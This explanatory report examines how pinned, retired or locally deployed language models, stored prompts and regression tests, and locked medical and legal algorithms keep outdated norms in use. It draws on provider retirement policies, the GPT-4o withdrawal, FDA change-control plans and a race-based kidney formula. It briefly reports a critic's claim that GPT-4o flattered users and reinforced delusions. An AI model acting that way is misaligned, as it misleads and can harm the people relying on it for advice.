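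The difference between behaviour and capability matters less for norms, because whether a model offers an opinion is itself behaviour. GPT-4 switched from offering opinions to declining within three months. GPT-3.5 kept answering the poll questions but changed 27% of its answers, whereas running the same snapshot twice changed only 3% to 7%. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the new answers were closer to public opinion. An update can evidently change the views a model expresses without necessarily making them more current.

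In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as regressed if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three tests, yet between 5% and 8.3% of the questions in each test regressed. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking forgave small differences in format. Software that parses a model's output is also strict about format, so a company could reject the newer model over differences that a human reader would barely notice.

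*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared three dated versions of GPT-4o, and three of Llama, on requirements that a prompt might or might not state. Performance got worse after an update in about 23% of cases, and large drops were almost twice as common when the prompt left the requirement unstated. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Many workplace norms also go unstated. Few companies would think to write "treat a father's leave like a mother's" in a prompt, so on such points the assistant relies on the model's defaults, which an update can change.

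### How tests can preserve old norms

In software, a regression is something that worked before an update and fails after it. People rarely disagree about whether a program got the arithmetic right, but advice to managers counts as having "worked" if it matched what the company approved when it wrote the test.

Verint's migration is a harmless example of the procedure. Casey and colleagues used the old model as the benchmark for acceptable quality. They searched the new models' answers for phrases the company disliked, such as "according to", and their method for fixing such faults was to change the prompt and test again. The same steps would work just as well on a difference in norms.

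In a hypothetical example, a company launches a staff assistant in 2023 with 200 stored questions and approved answers. In one, a manager asks for a message to a man about to start three months of parental leave. The approved answer congratulates him and asks him to stay reachable for urgent matters. In 2026 the company tries a newer model, whose draft congratulates him, names the colleague covering his work and tells him not to check his messages. An automatic grader compares this draft with the approved answer, finds the request to stay reachable missing, and records a failure.

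Suppose 12 of the 200 tests fail. In nine of them, the new model got a leave entitlement wrong or broke the parser's format. In the other three, it applied a different norm. The test report lists all 12 as regressions. An engineer with two weeks to finish the job corrects the nine errors and adds a few lines to the system prompt, including one that tells the assistant to ask staff on leave to remain reachable. All 200 tests now pass, and the company switches models.

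The 2023 norm used to come from the old model's weights and would have disappeared when the provider retired that model. Now it is an explicit instruction, which the company will probably copy into the prompts for later models. It also applies only to the cases the tests covered, so the assistant may ask a father on parental leave to stay reachable but tell his colleague on sick leave to ignore all email.

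The newer answer isn't necessarily right. The company may have a good reason to want its staff reachable, or the new wording may reflect the provider's taste more than any change in society. The failed test is useful because it reveals the difference, but it would be a mistake to let an engineer resolve it as a technical fault, since the decision belongs to the people responsible for staff policy.

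Better tests would reduce the problem. A company can store a requirement, such as "states the correct entitlement", instead of a whole answer, or it can grade answers against its current policy documents. In Verint's test on its own customer-service questions, a grader that compared answers with stored ones accepted 86% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. A grader that checked them against the source documents accepted 91% of the right answers and 38% of the wrong ones. The samples were small, so the difference is uncertain. Checking against documents also keeps the test up to date when the company revises its leave policy.

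We don't know how often companies use prompts to restore an older model's norms, but Kim's data suggest that many don't test enough to do so. Only 4.5% of the developers' notes on their changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, and 8% involved changes to prompts. Most of these projects presumably adopt a new model's norms without anyone examining them. Kim sampled public code, and large companies may well test more, which would make the most careful companies also the most likely to carry old norms forward.

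### Who decides when the norms change

An alias avoids much of this and brings in a newer model within days. But it also lets the provider change how a company's assistant treats people without asking the company. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 revision to the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. One change clarified which relational interactions with teenagers are appropriate. A homework software company that used an alias would get the new behaviour as soon as the alias moved to a model that had it, whether or not the company wanted it.

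A company may gain only a modest benefit in return. In the invented figures used earlier, keeping a snapshot for one more year adds only 2 points to a gap that was already 10 points at launch. Providers also retire hosted models, which limits how long a company can pin one. System prompts and stored answers have no such limit, so over a decade they could leave a company further out of date than pinning does.

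Companies can also compromise between a permanent pin and a bare alias by pinning a snapshot and reviewing it on fixed dates, say every six months. Someone from the department concerned would read the prompt, a sample of recent answers, and the approved answers in the tests. This can catch an outdated norm even when no new model is available, though a sudden change, such as a court ruling, needs an extra review.

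In a staged rollout, the company sends a small share of requests to the new version, compares the results and gradually increases the share. This reveals differences on questions that nobody thought to store, but during the rollout two employees in the same position may get different advice. The company also can't rely on an automatic signal to identify the answers worth reading. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that no single measure, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which cases an update would make worse. It suggests falling back on the old model for suspicious cases. If large disagreement between the versions triggers the fallback, the cases where a norm has changed may be the ones that go back to the old model.

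A company can also use an alias with an alert, so that its tests run whenever the alias moves to a new snapshot. This gives the company new norms soonest, but people may receive the new answers before anyone reads the test results. That is a reasonable risk for a tool that tidies meeting notes. For an assistant that advises on leave or dismissal, a pinned snapshot with scheduled reviews seems better, provided the reviewers are allowed to change the approved answers as well as the model.

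## What happens to norms when a provider retires a model

A company that pins a snapshot can use it only until the provider retires it. The provider first deprecates the model, announcing that it no longer recommends it and setting a retirement date. On that date, it stops serving the model. Retirement limits the age of the weights behind a provider's interface, but it may not fully prevent normative staleness in business software.

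### From release to retirement

The largest providers use different names for these stages and restrict new access at different times. OpenAI lists a model as active, then deprecated, then shut down. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* includes a "legacy" stage for models that get no more updates but have no end date yet. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, closes a model to new customers 12 months after launch but lets existing customers keep using it. Google Cloud blocks new access one month before a model's retirement.

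| Provider | Minimum notice for a standard model | Promised time in service | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | None | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | At least about a year | Fail |
| Google | Varies | An earliest retirement date for some models | Fail, or go to a newer model |
| Microsoft | 60 days | 18 months, or 12 for some models | Fail, or go to a newer model |

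Only Microsoft sets an end date at launch, and it says it grants no extensions. Anthropic's "not sooner than" dates guarantee a minimum life, so they don't limit a model's age. OpenAI promises six months' notice, with an exception for safety or compliance concerns, but it doesn't always give that much. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4.1 and two snapshots of GPT-4o would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027, and listed no reason for the short notice. A developer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

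Google sometimes moves customers to a new model much faster. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and deprecated it on 8 October, eight weeks later. Since then, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash, even when a company had named that exact version to avoid unexpected changes.

None of the four companies gives dated norms as a reason for retiring a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe retirement as making way for safer and more capable models. "Safer" could cover some norms, such as which requests a model refuses, but neither company explains it that way. Anthropic's more specific reason is that it needs the computing capacity for new releases. Google also cited capacity in September 2026, when it limited the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them. The notices for older GPT models in OpenAI's *Deprecations* mention declining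 use, reliability, and making it easier for developers to choose a model.

The companies also don't tell customers to check a successor's norms. OpenAI suggests running typical requests through both models and comparing the outputs, speed and cost. Microsoft recommends checking benchmark rankings and testing models on the customer's own work. A customer comparing outputs could notice a changed norm, but only if they were looking for one.

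### How old a model is when it retires

A model's training text is already old at release, so the text's age when the model is retired is the time from training cutoff to release plus the time in service. OpenAI released the snapshot gpt-4-0314 in March 2023, about 18 months after the September 2021 cutoff for most of its training data. OpenAI shut it down on 26 March 2026, after three years of service, when almost all of its training text was at least four and a half years old.

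The table shows the same calculation for other models, counted from the end of the cutoff month and rounded to whole months. The last row covers a version that customers have fine-tuned on their own data and that Microsoft plans to serve until October 2027.

| Model | Training cutoff | Snapshot date | Retirement date | Months in service | Age of newest text, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 | 28 |
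| GPT-4o, first version | October 2023 | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 | 36 |
| gpt-4-0314 | September 2021 | March 2023 | March 2026 | 36 | 54 |
| gpt-4-0613 | September 2021 | June 2023 | October 2026 | 40 | 61 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned, at Microsoft | October 2023 | August 2024 | October 2027 | 38 | 47 |

Providers now retire models sooner. Anthropic served Claude 3 Haiku for 25 months, but Claude Opus 4.1 for only 12 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 14. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to keep the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for more than 28 months, until 1 October 2026, and GPT-4.1 for 18 months, until 14 October. On the same schedule, OpenAI's standard models dated December 2025 or later had only 12 months. The October date for GPT-4o still stood in early September, according to news.baeke.info (2026), but Microsoft had already moved customers on its Standard service from that version to GPT-5.1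 on 31 March.

The same model can also last longer with one seller than with another. On the dates above, OpenAI retires GPT-4.1 three months later than Microsoft does. Microsoft's June schedule kept GPT-5 until February 2027, but OpenAI plans to shut it down on 11 December 2026. Dates can differ even within one company. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer's post on a Google forum, reports finding no shutdown date for the model on one Google platform and 20 October 2026 on another.

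Under the invented figures used earlier, retirement prevents only the largest gaps between a model's norms and current ones. A norm moves 2 points a year and every model starts 5 years behind, so the gap is already 10 points at release. A model that retires after 12 months ends its service with a gap of 12 points, and one that lasts 40 months, like gpt-4-0613, ends with a gap of about 17. A copy that stayed in use for ten years would reach 30.

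### What a new model doesn't change

A customer's prompts, filters and approved answers outlast the model. OpenAI recently gave many customers a reason to review their prompts when it scheduled its prompt-storage feature to shut down on 30 November 2026. It advised them to move the stored prompts into their own code. That is sensible engineering advice, but a team that follows it will also copy any outdated instructions.

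An old prompt may have more effect after an upgrade, because newer models tend to follow instructions more closely. Suppose a prompt from 2023 tells an assistant to address customers as "Sir" or "Madam". The old model may often have left the title out. The newer model would use one every time, including for customers who want neither.

The new model's norms may not be much more current, since even the 2026 models that Daryani and colleagues tested seemed to lag years behind the latest surveys. The recommended replacement also isn't always a recent model. In its June schedule, Microsoft named GPT-4.1 mini, due to retire on 14 October 2026, as the replacement for GPT-4o mini, due to retire just 13 days earlier.

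If requests to a retired model fail, somebody has to edit the software and has a chance to read what the new model writes. An automatic upgrade, such as an alias that moves to a new snapshot, requires no edit, so the new model can go into use without anyone checking its output. For an assistant that advises on matters such as employee dismissals, a brief failure may be better than an unexamined change.

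### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT, its consumer product, twice, first in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users objected, and Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future retirement. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later.

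OpenAI explained its decision to retire GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. The #keep4o campaign organised against the retirement. Its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and complained of broken promises about how long the model would last.

The dispute was partly about norms for how affectionate a chatbot should be with someone who is attached to it. Users told OpenAI they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. According to Fortune, some also objected to guardrails in GPT-5.2 that were meant to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationships they had formed with GPT-4o. OpenAI's norms had changed since 2024, and these users preferred the earlier ones.

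Critics thought users' attachment to GPT-4o was a reason to retire it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's argument that the model was especially prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and that the campaign to save it was evidence of the problem. This plausibly explains some users' attachment, but their protest doesn't show that the model was bad for them, because people also protest when they lose something that was good for them. Even if the critics are right, someone who already relies on a model for life advice may suffer if it disappears without warning, a point the programmer Simon Willison passed on about the first withdrawal.

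The 0.1% figure shows that few people were still using GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so the model contributed little to the average gap there. Low use doesn't mean the public had accepted the newer norm, because after August 2025 only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o, and most people use a product's default model.

The protest also influenced the newer models. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that it added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Businesses can carry an old model's norms forward through their tests, and here OpenAI carried some forward because users asked for them. A successor may therefore resemble the model it replaces in the ways users cared about most.

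Some users still had access to GPT-4o after its retirement in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using it in their custom assistants until 3 April. Two snapshots remain available to developers until January 2027, 17 months after OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT.

### Storing a model and serving it

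Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model forces users to switch, keeps researchers from using it in comparisons, and creates risks for safety and for the model's welfare, if it has any. To reduce these problems, Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. The retirement policies of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft contain no such commitment.

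A retired model that is stored but not used has a share of use *wᵢ* of zero in the formula for the average gap, so preserving it adds nothing to normative staleness. If Anthropic reopened its old models to the public, their share would rise, but people would probably choose them knowing that they were old. That is a much smaller concern than an old model inside a product whose users don't know which model it uses.

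Preserving retired models could be very useful for research. In October 2026, for example, someone asked on OpenAI's forum for archived outputs of a withdrawn GPT-3.5 snapshot. With preserved weights, researchers could ask a 2024 model the questions from a 2030 survey. But they would need access, which storage alone doesn't provide.

Some customers can keep a model in service past its normal end date. OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown and refers them to its sales team. Microsoft serves some fine-tuned models for a year after it retires the originals. In the Microsoft blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) explained that hundreds of customers relied on such models and gave March 2027 as the end date. Microsoft has since moved it to October 2027. OpenAI, by contrast, shuts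 down fine-tuned models together with the originals.

In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer with a family wellness app described a notice from Google that put Gemini 2.5 Flash into a scheme called Extended Lifecycle Access from October 2026. The customer was willing to move to a newer model but had to keep the processing in Canada, and the recommended replacements seemed to run only in the United States, in the European Union or on Google's global service. A company can therefore need an old model because of a rule unrelated to the model's behaviour.

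Neither OpenAI nor Google publishes prices for these arrangements alongside its retirement terms. If the arrangements mainly suit large customers, the oldest hosted models may end up in widely used products, and lists of retirement dates won't show this.

### When a host drops an open-weight model

Many companies use open-weight models through a cloud host because they don't want to run the hardware themselves. The host can retire these models too, even though it didn't develop them. Databricks' *AI models maintenance policy* gives customers 30 or 90 days' notice, after which any software that uses the model stops working. When retiring models, Databricks considers their popularity, how heavily customers use them and whether a suitable replacement exists. DigitalOcean, another cloud company, gives 14 days' notice under its *Model Support Policy*.

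Open-weight models can stay on these services for a long time. Databricks retired the last of its Llama 2 models in February 2026, about 31 months after Meta released them. Microsoft scheduled several Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models for retirement in June 2026.

The suggested replacement often comes from another developer. DigitalOcean recommends DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to former users of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and GLM-5.3 Flash to former users of Google's Gemma 4. Both replacements come from Chinese companies. The new model may be more recent, but different people chose its training data and wrote the guidelines for its raters, possibly with a different public in mind. A customer who notices that the answers have changed can't easily tell whether they reflect newer norms or another company's norms.

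Customers may also have to switch models again soon. DigitalOcean dropped Llama 3.3 70B on 18 August 2026, and one of the two replacements it lists is Llama 4 Maverick, which it dropped on 10 November. Anyone who chose Maverick in August had to test a second new model within three months. Repeated moves at short notice leave little time to examine a model's norms. They also make it more attractive to run a copy that nobody can withdraw.

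When a host retires an open-weight model, a customer can move to another host that still offers it, or download the weights and run them. Running a small model is easy. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single good graphics card. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and takes up about 810 gigabytes, so running it requires a server or two full of specialised chips. A host's decision may therefore come close to ending the use of a very large model. Customers who run a model on their own machines have no retirement date to meet and get no notice recommending a newer model.

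## Locked algorithms and change control in regulated fields

Most businesses can replace an old model as soon as they have tested a new one. A company that sells medical software in the United States may also need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews a particular version of each product. Change control is the set of rules for altering, testing and approving a system after it enters use. These rules protect people from untested changes, but they can also give companies a reason to leave old norms in place.

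### Locked and adaptive algorithms

In 2019 the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* defined a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and "does not change with use", such as a fixed look-up table. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan might get one result before an update and another afterwards. The AI products the FDA had authorised by then were typically locked.

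The manufacturer of a locked algorithm can still retrain it, test it and release a new version, which is then locked.

The FDA's definition of a locked algorithm requires it to give the same result each time it receives the same input. A pinned language model can answer the same question differently each time, so it isn't locked by this definition, even though its norms are fixed.

So far this has hardly mattered for medical devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA had authorised about 1,450 devices with AI by June 2026, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, and apparently none of them used generative AI. Many hospital uses of language models don't need authorisation, because Congress has excluded software for administrative support and some software that advises professionals and lets them check the basis for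 its advice. A hospital can therefore change the assistant that drafts its letters without asking the FDA, or leave an outdated one in place for years.

### The case for locking

The best argument for locking an algorithm is that safety evidence applies only to the version tested. Suppose a trial shows that a program finds 95 of every 100 tumours. After retraining, it might find 97 but miss a rare type that the old version caught. The trial can't reveal this because it didn't include the new version. Xu and Wu's tests showed that updates to language models do have such effects. A faulty update sent to every hospital at once can harm many patients before anyone notices. A fixed version also makes errors easier to investigate, as it does for businesses that pin a snapshot.

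According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally requires a new submission.

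This is a good reason to test every change, but a weaker reason to avoid change altogether. A trial tests a program on particular patients, at a time when doctors have particular views about what counts as a good result. Patients and medical practice change even when the program is locked, so after ten years the original trial may be a poor guide to how well the program serves its patients.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure how well AI devices perform in real use. Congress has also told the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee devices after they enter service.

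### Approving changes in advance

The FDA can also approve some changes before a company makes them, based on a document called a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised this in 2022. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The guidance isn't legally binding and covers only devices with AI, but the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on such plans for medical devices generally.

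The earlier version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), includes a hypothetical example of software that watches intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms, so it submits a plan with three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. Here, the company will retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.
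- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes pass marks set in advance. The false alarm rate must fall significantly, and the share of real emergencies that the software detects must stay within a stated margin of the original.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, including the risk of unintended bias.

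The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the retrained model later passes both tests, the company can release it without a new submission, though it must record the change and should tell users about it. If the model fails for a reason the company can't resolve, it must record the failure and keep the existing version.

In another version of the example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The company wants to advertise this, but the plan doesn't mention prediction or any way to test it, so the company needs a new submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise a similar example from the August 2025 version. Under its plan, a tool that analyses photographs of skin could accept them from more smartphones if the cameras met a minimum standard. The company couldn't use the plan to add thermal imaging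 or to offer the tool directly to patients.

A company usually needs a new submission to make a significant change that isn't in its plan, to make a planned change in a way the plan doesn't describe, or to change the plan itself. Planned changes must keep the device within its intended use. A company that departs from its plan may be selling what US law calls an "adulterated" or "misbranded" device.

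Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had an authorised plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Manufacturers of the other 751 can make minor changes without a submission, but they must submit significant ones for review. Dabek and colleagues call the low figure a possible missed opportunity and conclude that unidentified barriers remain.

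Even an approved update may not reach every patient. The FDA suggests that companies consider whether users will be able to opt out of updates, and a hospital that opts out keeps the older version.

### A kidney formula that went out of date

For many years, American doctors used a formula that rated Black patients' kidneys as healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test result. The formula was far simpler than a language model, but it was locked in the FDA's sense, and its effects can be calculated exactly.

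Doctors measure kidney function by how much blood the kidneys filter, called the glomerular filtration rate (GFR). They usually estimate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The 2009 CKD-EPI equation also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, which turned an estimate of 18 into about 20.9.

The difference mattered because adults in the United States can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR falls to 20 or below. A non-Black patient with an estimate of 18 qualified, but a Black patient with the same age, sex and blood test didn't, because their estimate before multiplication had to fall to about 17.3. If kidney function declines by 2 points a year, a rate invented for illustration, the fall from 20 to 17.3 takes about 16 months.

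In September 2021, a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new kidney-function equation that does not use race. Inker and colleagues had refitted the whole formula rather than just deleting the race multiplier. For a 50-year-old man whose result under the old equation was 18, or 20.9 if he was Black, the new equation gives about 19 regardless of race.

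Laboratories then had to change their own software. When Genzen and colleagues surveyed American laboratories in March 2022, six months after the recommendation, many had not yet switched. The national transplant network stopped allowing race-based estimates for its waiting list in July 2022.

Switching to a race-neutral formula did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost. From January 2023, the US transplant network required transplant centres to identify Black patients who would have qualified earlier under such a formula and to correct their records. By March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had been credited with an average of two more years of waiting time, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, which runs the waiting list. The correction came too late for patients who had died while waiting. It also depended on old test results, so a hospital that replaces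 an outdated algorithm may need to keep the records required to recalculate past decisions.

Lung medicine has made a similar change. Doctors measure how much air a patient can blow out and compare it with the normal value for someone of the same age, sex and height. Older equations for the normal value also used race, so a Black patient could have a lower result than a white patient and still count as normal. Newer equations use an average across races. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) calculates that using these equations amounts to assuming that social conditions caused 62% of the gap in lung function between Black and white Americans in a national health survey from 2007 to 2012. Deciding what counts as normal requires a judgment about which differences medicine should accept, as well as measurement. At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity,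 according to the paper.

### Could a change plan cover a new norm?

If a manufacturer in 2020 had sold a device that used the 2009 kidney equation and had an approved change plan, could the manufacturer have switched to the new equation without another submission?

The FDA expects medical practice to change, and its 2024 text recommends that companies explain how newer data will keep a device in line with the current "standard of care". It also suggests that they consider whether to judge an update by a different reference standard (the measure of the right answer) than the original device. Some American hospitals had already stopped using race in kidney estimates by 2020, so a manufacturer could have foreseen the change, listed a new equation as a planned modification and described how it would test the equation.

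The pass marks would have been harder to write. Inker and colleagues compared both equations with direct measurements of kidney function. The 2009 equation typically overestimated GFR by 3.7 points in Black patients and 0.5 points in everyone else. The new one typically underestimated it by 3.6 points in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in everyone else. A plan might reasonably have required that errors not increase in any group. The new equation would have failed because its typical error was larger for patients who weren't Black, and the manufacturer would then have had to keep the old equation or make a new submission.

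The profession accepted this loss of accuracy because it no longer thought a patient's race should decide which formula applied. A test written under the earlier norm can't reflect that reason. Similarly, if hospitals decided that constant false alarms from the intensive-care alarm were the greater danger, they might accept a few more missed emergencies in exchange for far fewer false alarms. The manufacturer could train a model to do this, but it would fail the original test if detection fell outside the permitted margin.

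An update made only because a norm shifted could fit a change control plan if the company had foreseen the shift and written its tests for the new norm. An update in response to a sudden shift would usually need a new submission if it significantly affected the device's safety or effectiveness. That seems a reasonable safeguard, since a company could otherwise describe a drop in accuracy as a change in values. But the old norm stays in use while the company prepares its case and the FDA reviews it.

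The FDA also recommends that companies consider whether to rerun old patient data on an updated model and tell patients if the new result is meaningfully different. This would have helped kidney patients, whose transplant centres had to do something similar by hand.

### Language models that repeated the old formulas

In 2023, language models were still recommending race-based formulas that the medical profession had dropped. Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude between May and August, asking each model nine questions five times. Two doctors checked every answer for discredited claims about race, and a third settled disagreements.

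Both OpenAI models sometimes used race when asked how to calculate GFR, even when the question didn't mention race. Some answers justified this with the false claim that Black people have different muscle mass and therefore more creatinine. For lung capacity, the models gave race-based answers only when the question mentioned a Black man or woman. One GPT-4 answer gave normal values as 10–15% lower for Black people.

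The dates of GPT-4's training text suggest why it got the kidney question wrong. Most of that text ended in September 2021, the month the task force made its recommendation, so the model had learned from decades of text with the old formula and almost none with the new one. The lung answers are less clearly out of date, because the professional statement that Omiye and colleagues cite was published only in 2023. A doctor who gave the same answer in 2022 would have been following common practice.

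Other questions tested beliefs that were never true. All four models wrongly said that skin thickness differs between Black and white people. None claimed that white people have larger brains, and some answers called the idea racist. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human raters may have corrected the models on well-known falsehoods. If so, post-training updated the subjects that raters thought to check but missed a technical formula that mattered to patients.

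The study was small, and the models it tested are now old. It measured whether a model gave at least one bad answer in five attempts, so it can't show how often a doctor would have seen one. It also didn't test whether any doctor acted on the advice.

*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases in large language models* (2024) describes a rerun of the nine questions on two of Google's medical models, Med-PaLM and the newer Med-PaLM 2. Med-PaLM 2's answers on lung capacity, brain size and the genetic basis of race contained no inappropriate race-based content, but some of the problems that Omiye and colleagues had found appeared elsewhere. When raters had a preference, health equity experts favoured the newer model's answers and doctors favoured the older model's. These preferences are uncertain because there were only nine questions, but they show that an update can seem better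 to one group of experts and worse to another.

Asking a model to recite a formula may not reveal how it uses a patient's details. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) tests this more directly. The study gave three language models 20,000 simulated patients, described by age, sex, creatinine and race, and asked them to estimate each patient's GFR. Researchers can use such data to measure how much a model's estimates depend on race. A hospital could use the same method on a pinned model each time a medical formula changed.

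### Risk scores that outlast a reform

A locked algorithm can also become wrong because a reform succeeds. Many American courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or be arrested again. *Danger Ahead* (Koepke and Robinson, 2018) calls some of these estimates "zombie predictions" because the tools are based on cases handled under older bail systems and can't account for reforms that have since reduced the risk.

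Suppose that 20 of every 100 defendants with a certain record used to miss court. The court then starts sending text message reminders, and the number falls to 12. A score based on the old cases still puts their risk at 20%. If judges usually detain anyone above 15%, they will jail people whose risk is now only 12%. This also removes some of the evidence that would correct the score, because no one can observe whether detained defendants would have come to court.

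These invented numbers show how a stale fact can preserve an old norm. The reform reflected a new view that courts should help people show up for hearings instead of jailing them in advance. A frozen score keeps producing detention recommendations at the old rate, even if every judge agrees with the reform. The court can retrain the score only once it has enough cases from the new system, which may take years. Until then, it could raise the threshold for detention or stop using the score.

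Banking regulators have relied more on regular review. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told American banks to review each model at least once a year and to monitor whether changes in products, customers or markets meant that it needed adjustment or replacement. But much of this checking compares predictions with results, which may not reveal an outdated norm. A lending model might predict defaults accurately from information that most people have come to think a bank shouldn't use.

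### Whether the EU AI Act rewards leaving a system alone

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider set out in advance don't count as substantial modifications. As with the FDA's plans, a provider can therefore prepare for an expected change in norms.

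A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. This may discourage a company from retraining a recruitment tool it has bought, even when the tool's norms are plainly out of date.

Article 111 of the EU AI Act applies the high-risk rules to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after a cut-off date. That date was originally 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed both the high-risk rules and the cut-off. Both dates are now 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

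Two hypothetical companies sell identical software for screening job applications in November 2027. Both products mark down applicants who took several years off to raise children. In 2029 one company retrains its software to stop doing this. If the retraining counts as a significant design change, the company must now meet all the high-risk requirements, including documentation, risk management and human oversight. The other company leaves its software alone and has none of these duties. In this case the Act does give companies an incentive to leave a system unchanged, and the incentive is strongest for a company whose product would need the most work to comply.

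The exemption may also help old designs spread. When the European Commission proposed the amendment in 2025, it explained that a company could keep selling new copies of an exempt system after the cut-off as long as the design stayed the same. The exemption would then set no limit on how long new customers could adopt a model, however old it was at the cut-off.

This advantage has limits. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. The Act's bans on certain practices apply to old and new systems alike, and so does discrimination law, which might already forbid the software's treatment of parents. Product liability and the separate duties of general-purpose model developers may also push companies to act. Some customers will probably insist on a system that meets the full requirements.

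No company has yet faced this choice, because the high-risk rules haven't started to apply. If regulators then consider retraining a significant change but not a new instruction in the prompt, companies will have a reason to correct old norms through the prompt alone, which fixes only the cases someone thought to mention.

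## Models built into phones, cars and other devices

A provider can retire a hosted model for all its customers on one day, but a model inside a phone keeps running until somebody replaces it, so the maker has to update each device separately. Some devices get a new model every few months, while others may run their original model until their owners throw them away.

Most local models today are in phones and personal computers. Google (2026) announced in April that Gemini Nano, its language model for phones, was available on more than 140 million devices. The total must be higher, because Apple and Microsoft have their own local models, though they don't seem to publish comparable figures. None of these companies reports how many owners use the features.

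The models mostly do small jobs. Google's *About Android AICore* lists proofreading, suggested replies, summaries of recordings, translation and scam detection. Even small jobs involve norms. Suggesting a reply requires assumptions about how to address the other person, and making a message sound more professional requires assumptions about what counts as professional.

Local models also have advantages. The text stays on the phone, which matters a lot if the message is about an illness or a divorce. The features work without a connection, and app developers pay no server fee for each request.

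### Four ways to deliver a model

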